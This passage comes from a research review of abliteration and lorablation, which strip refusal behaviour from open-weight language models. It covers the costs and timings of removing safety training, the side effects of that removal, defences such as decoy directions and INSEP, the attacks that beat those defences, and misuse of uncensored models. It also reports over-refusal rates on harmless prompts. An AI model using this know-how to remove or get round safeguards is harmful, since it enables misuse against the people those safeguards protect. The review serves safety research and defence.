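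Control experiments on the weakest pair suggest that the content of the mixture matters. The real method reduced refusals by 81 percentage points and a random direction reduced them by 2.1, while a mixture that described mathematics slightly increased refusals.

Cristofano interprets the results as evidence of a refusal mechanism common to many models, and emphasises that the method uses no examples of refusal from the recipient. The paper's appendix weakens that claim. It defines some of the 20 concepts by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and another by contrasting compliant answers with refusals, and the method records the recipient's activations for all of these. Arditi and colleagues also found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, so much of the information needed to locate it in the recipient may come from the recipient itself. If so, the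 drop in refusals would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of what the two models have in common.

### Side effects of removing refusals

An adapter that reproduces an abliteration edit will probably reproduce many of its side effects. Apart from the leaderboard scores, nobody seems to have measured these in a lorablated model, so the evidence comes from models edited directly. On benchmarks of general ability, losses were near zero in the original research, but Labonne's Daredevil-8B scored lower on every test after the edit. More recent work has studied behaviour that these benchmarks do not cover.

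*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested abliterated models on a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Models read a fixed set of analysts' notes on a company and bet on whether its share price would rise or fall. The study compared the official versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with versions abliterated by huihui-ai, a prolific uploader. Each of the four models made five bets on each of 60 Warsaw-listed shares in each of 18 weeks, 21,600 decisions in total. No model ever refused, so any difference between an edited model and its original was a side effect of the edit.

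Both edited models were more optimistic, as Fafuła had predicted in a registration made before collecting the data. The share of bets on a rise was 12.2 percentage points higher for the edited Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points higher for the edited Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). When asked to name a weakness in their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words of doubt and more phrases like "although". On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma, which is too small to matter much in practice, and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. These results show that the effect on confidence can't be predicted from the edit alone.

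All four models produced valid output every time, and the two Qwen models did equally well on the other checks of form, so the edited models had not simply become worse at following instructions. They had not become better investors either, since none of the models showed any skill at predicting prices, and the edited Gemma's apparent gains in rising weeks became losses in falling ones.

The study covers one task and one uploader's edits, so the optimism might not appear on other tasks or with other versions of the method. Such comparisons can also easily go wrong. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting messages, which garbled its instructions, and Fafuła had to discard and repeat that run. In an earlier pilot, decisions often flipped on repeated runs of the same case, which Fafuła attributes largely to a complex prompt and to how the models were compressed. The mismatched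 scores for Hermes 3 may reflect a similar problem.

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) tested whether removing refusals helps with legitimate computer security work, as people sometimes argue to justify abliteration. The study used small models of up to 3 billion parameters and 60 prompts, including 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for help with misuse. Isaac and Gervais removed a single refusal direction while the models ran, without editing the weights. The average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the rate of compliance with the misuse requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The compliance rates are imprecise because there were only ten misuse requests, but the increase is large.

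Removing four directions at once gave a security score of 0.51 and left compliance with misuse at its original level. This suggests that the result depends heavily on which directions the researchers chose, since a broader removal might be expected to release more harmful behaviour. A LoRA adapter trained on examples of authorised security work did far better than either edit, with a security score of 0.87 and a misuse rate of 0.13. These small models struggled with security work mainly because they lacked the skill, not because they refused, and removing refusals could not teach them that skill as training did.

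## What it implies for safeguards in published weights, and how defences have fared (2024 to 2026)

Removing refusals from an open-weight model, sharing the result, and repeating the work when the developer releases a new version all take effort. The first two already took little effort before anyone lorablated a model. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported on 1 July 2024 that a single GPU could strip the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes. The standard fine-tuning method of the time took 5 and 45 minutes respectively, and cost under $0.50 and $2.50. Volkov estimated that the same job had needed hundreds of GPU-hours two years earlier. The altered models did about as well as the originals on exam-style benchmarks.

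Volkov noted that someone could share the result as an adapter of less than 100 MB, which anyone with a copy of Llama 3 could add to the model. Labonne's adapter for the 70B model was much larger, but a pure rank-one edit of that model would take up only about 9 MB.

With lorablation, people can reuse an adapter from the previous version of a model instead of searching for a refusal direction in the new one. This saves little work, though, because editing the new model directly is already easy. Labonne had abliterated Llama 3.1 8B directly before grimjim's transferred version appeared. Lorablation would matter more if refusals were hard to remove directly from a new release but easy to remove from its predecessor.

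### Whether newer models resist removal better

The developer of a recent removal method reported that ordinary abliteration works on older models but increasingly fails on new ones. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models, two from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. Young edited all ten models with Heretic, a public program that automates abliteration, using the same prompts and search budget for each. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 held-out harmful requests each edited model still refused.

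After direction-based removal, the newer releases had refusal rates between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than their predecessors. Young also tried a method that adjusts the weight matrices without estimating a refusal direction, and the difference then ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

These figures do not establish a general trend. The search for a good edit involves chance, and Young ran most of the searches only once. Young found that only the OLMo increase under direction-based removal clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The Gemma increase was measured on 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma refused less than the older one. The models in a pair also differ in size and partly in architecture, so a difference in refusals may not come from better safety training.

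Young edited every model directly and did not try to carry an edit from an older release to a newer one. Lorablation would not have been possible for most of the five pairs, because in three the releases have different numbers of layers, and in a fourth the newer model replaces many of its attention layers with a different type. Only the OLMo models match in both number of layers and total size. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were therefore an unusually favourable case, and a developer who changes a model's architecture for other reasons also makes old adapters useless.

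### How the defences work

Abliteration depends on estimating the refusal direction. A developer can train a model to keep refusing after someone removes that direction, or can make the direction hard to estimate.

Harethah Abu Shairah and colleagues took the first approach in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models to spread the refusal signal across many tokens of a response, so that it depends less on the start. According to Young, abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% in ordinary models. The researchers tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters against one kind of attack.

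Another training defence, refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), repeatedly removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. Its apparent strength depends heavily on the test. Young cites a fall in attack success from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) found that ReFAT held the standard attack to a 4.4% success rate on the same model, but Heretic still succeeded 85.3% of the time, close to its 88.7% on the undefended model.

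Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to hide the refusal direction. The method edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, replacing the refusal signal with small random vectors, or "aliases". It then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream to respond to the aliases as they did to the original signal. The model should behave as before, but comparing average activations should reveal less of the refusal signal to remove.

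Truong measured the defence's effect with a refusal score, on which negative values mean that the model has largely stopped refusing. After abliteration, Gemma 2 9B scored −16.0 without the defence and −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked. The defence also made Gemma less capable, lowering its GSM8K score from 56.2 to 33.6. Llama 3 8B lost little ability, but the defence raised its refusal score after abliteration only from 5.7 to 7.8. The undefended Llama's clearly positive score is odd, because Muhamed and colleagues got the same model to comply with 85% of harmful requests by removing the refusal direction while it ran. Truong's attack on Llama may have been weak.

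### Decoy directions

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal mechanism in place and add a false signal. They reprogram a few neurons that normally contribute little, so that on harmful requests these neurons write a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The difference in means is then roughly

d = a·r̂ + b·u

where u is the decoy direction and a and b are the strengths of the real and false signals. The cosine similarity between d and r̂ is

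c = a / √(a² + b²)

If the decoy is ten times as strong as the refusal signal, c is about 0.1, and removing d leaves 1 − c², or 99%, of the signal along r̂. The same formula describes a transferred edit whose direction doesn't match the recipient's. The paper proves a more general bound that also covers attackers who remove several directions at once.

On Llama 3 8B, the defence cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85.1% to 1.8% and that of Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. The standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in all six model families the researchers studied most closely. Each run of the method takes about two minutes on one GPU and leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. However, an attacker who adapted to the defence over eight rounds reached a worst-case success rate of 65% on Llama 3 8B. The best trained defence in the same test did slightly better, at 58%.

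### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a paper from J.P. Morgan Chase, train the model so that the estimate has little to find. Let p be the component of a request's activation along the estimated refusal direction. They define how separable the two kinds of request are as

(mean p on harmful − mean p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

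The value is high when the gap between the groups' averages is large compared with the spread within each group. A small adapter, trained before release, lowers this value, while other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Each training step concentrates on the requests that are still easiest to tell apart.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the probability that a random harmful request had a higher p than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, which is about chance. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the defended model could still distinguish them. Removing that direction did not stop the model refusing either, so it seems to carry information about a request's content rather than the decision to refuse.

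The researchers compared seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and one supplies the opening words of the answer. A classifier scored how harmful the responses were, from 0 to 1. Because a broken model also produces few harmful answers, they calculated a combined score that falls if responses become incoherent or evasive, if the model refuses harmless requests, or if it loses general knowledge.

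| Defence | Mean harm under attack | Mean combined score | Coherent responses, worst model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 99.0 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 97.5 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 18.6 |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 95.4 |

INSEP had the highest combined score on every model. The refusal aliases had a low harm score partly because the model was damaged, and ReFAT did worse than no defence. However, Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild both methods from their papers, so the original versions might do better. INSEP was weakest on Mistral 7B, where mean harm under the four weight-editing attacks ranged from 0.27 to 0.37. On Phi-4, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from about 10% to 22%.

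This is the best published result for a defence against abliteration, but it comes from the method's own developers. Their attacks also estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. When the researchers repeated one attack on the 1B model with unrelated prompts, harm stayed at 0.033. Decoy directions appeared too late for them to include in their tests, so nobody has directly compared the two most promising defences.

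### Which attackers the tests cover

None of this makes refusals permanent, because someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main comparison but tried it on Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 training steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. Fine-tuning a 70B model took Volkov 45 minutes in 2024, so a defence that stops only abliteration still leaves a quick attack available. Defences designed for fine-tuning also leave models open to abliteration. Young cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which abliteration succeeded 79 to 98% of the time against models with such defences, compared with 99% against the undefended model.

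In INSEP's threat model, the attacker downloads the defended model and estimates the refusal direction from it. A lorablation adapter instead contains an edit made on an earlier, undefended model, so corrupting the estimate on the new model does not change the edit. The papers on refusal aliases, decoy directions and INSEP report no test against such an edit.

Two of the three papers exclude the closely related case in which the attacker has the unprotected original model. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the model as it was before the defence. Truong writes that the method is for developers to use before they first release a model's weights, and is pointless if an attacker has the unprotected original. A predecessor differs from the unprotected original, since further training may have changed both the weights along the old direction and the direction the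 model uses. But when a new release is as close to its predecessor as Llama 3.1 was to Llama 3, the assumption that the attacker has only the defended model is doubtful.

It is hard to predict how well the defences would resist a transferred adapter. If INSEP's training moves refusal into parts of the model that the old edit doesn't touch, the adapter should fail, much as grimjim's partly did on SuperNova-Lite. But Brugere and colleagues did not measure how far a defended model still relies on the direction it used before training. Decoy directions leave the original mechanism in place by design, so they seem more vulnerable if their assumption fails. A defence is likely to be most useful in the first release of a model family, or in a release that changes the architecture, because no compatible undefended version is then in circulation.

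### Arguments about publishing models without refusals

One argument for publishing such models is that safety training makes models refuse reasonable requests. Muhamed and colleagues tested six unedited models on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Five answered 94 to 98% of them, but Gemma 2 9B answered only 80.4%. But there are narrower remedies than removing all refusals. On Llama 3 8B with the decoy defence, the researchers removed a direction estimated from wrongly refused harmless requests. The share of harmless requests answered rose from 91.6% to 99.2%, while compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed at 0.4%.

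The case for removing refusals to help security work is weaker on current evidence, since Isaac and Gervais found that doing so barely improved small models' defensive work. Research is a better reason, because Arditi and colleagues learned how refusal works by removing it, and researchers need edited models to test defences. It is less clear whether they also need to publish those models, and practice differs. Young withheld five edited models but released 41 so that others could check the results, while Brugere and colleagues released none. Since an edit costs so little, other researchers can usually recreate a model from a description of the method, though perhaps not exactly.

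The main argument against publishing is misuse. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, analysed the links between 17,104 models on Hugging Face and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They checked a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored. They also found uncensored models behind 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications on GitHub, and 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The uses included erotic role-play, some of it involving the sexual abuse of children, as well as malicious code and help with hacking.

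These counts do not measure the effect of abliteration. Lin, Li and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks safeguards for any reason, including models that never had safety training. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral 7B v0.1, which its developer released without safeguards. Most of the GitHub applications offered uncensored chat, which is not necessarily harmful. Muhamed and colleagues cite a narrower count from another 2025 study, which found more than 8,600 models modified to remove safety behaviour. More than half were in a format meant for ordinary home computers.

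The harm from publishing one more edited model depends on what its users could have done without it. Removing refusals takes few resources, and thousands of edited models are already available, so someone with technical skill gains little from another upload. A ready-made model matters more to people who would not edit one themselves. Ordinary refusals may also be a weak barrier in some areas. Muhamed and colleagues cite a controlled study of biology tasks with possible harmful uses, in which novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting potentially harmful information despite the safeguards.

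Removing refusals does not make a model more capable, so the stakes depend largely on how good open-weight models are. Muhamed and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that these models trail the state of the art by about three months on average. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it.
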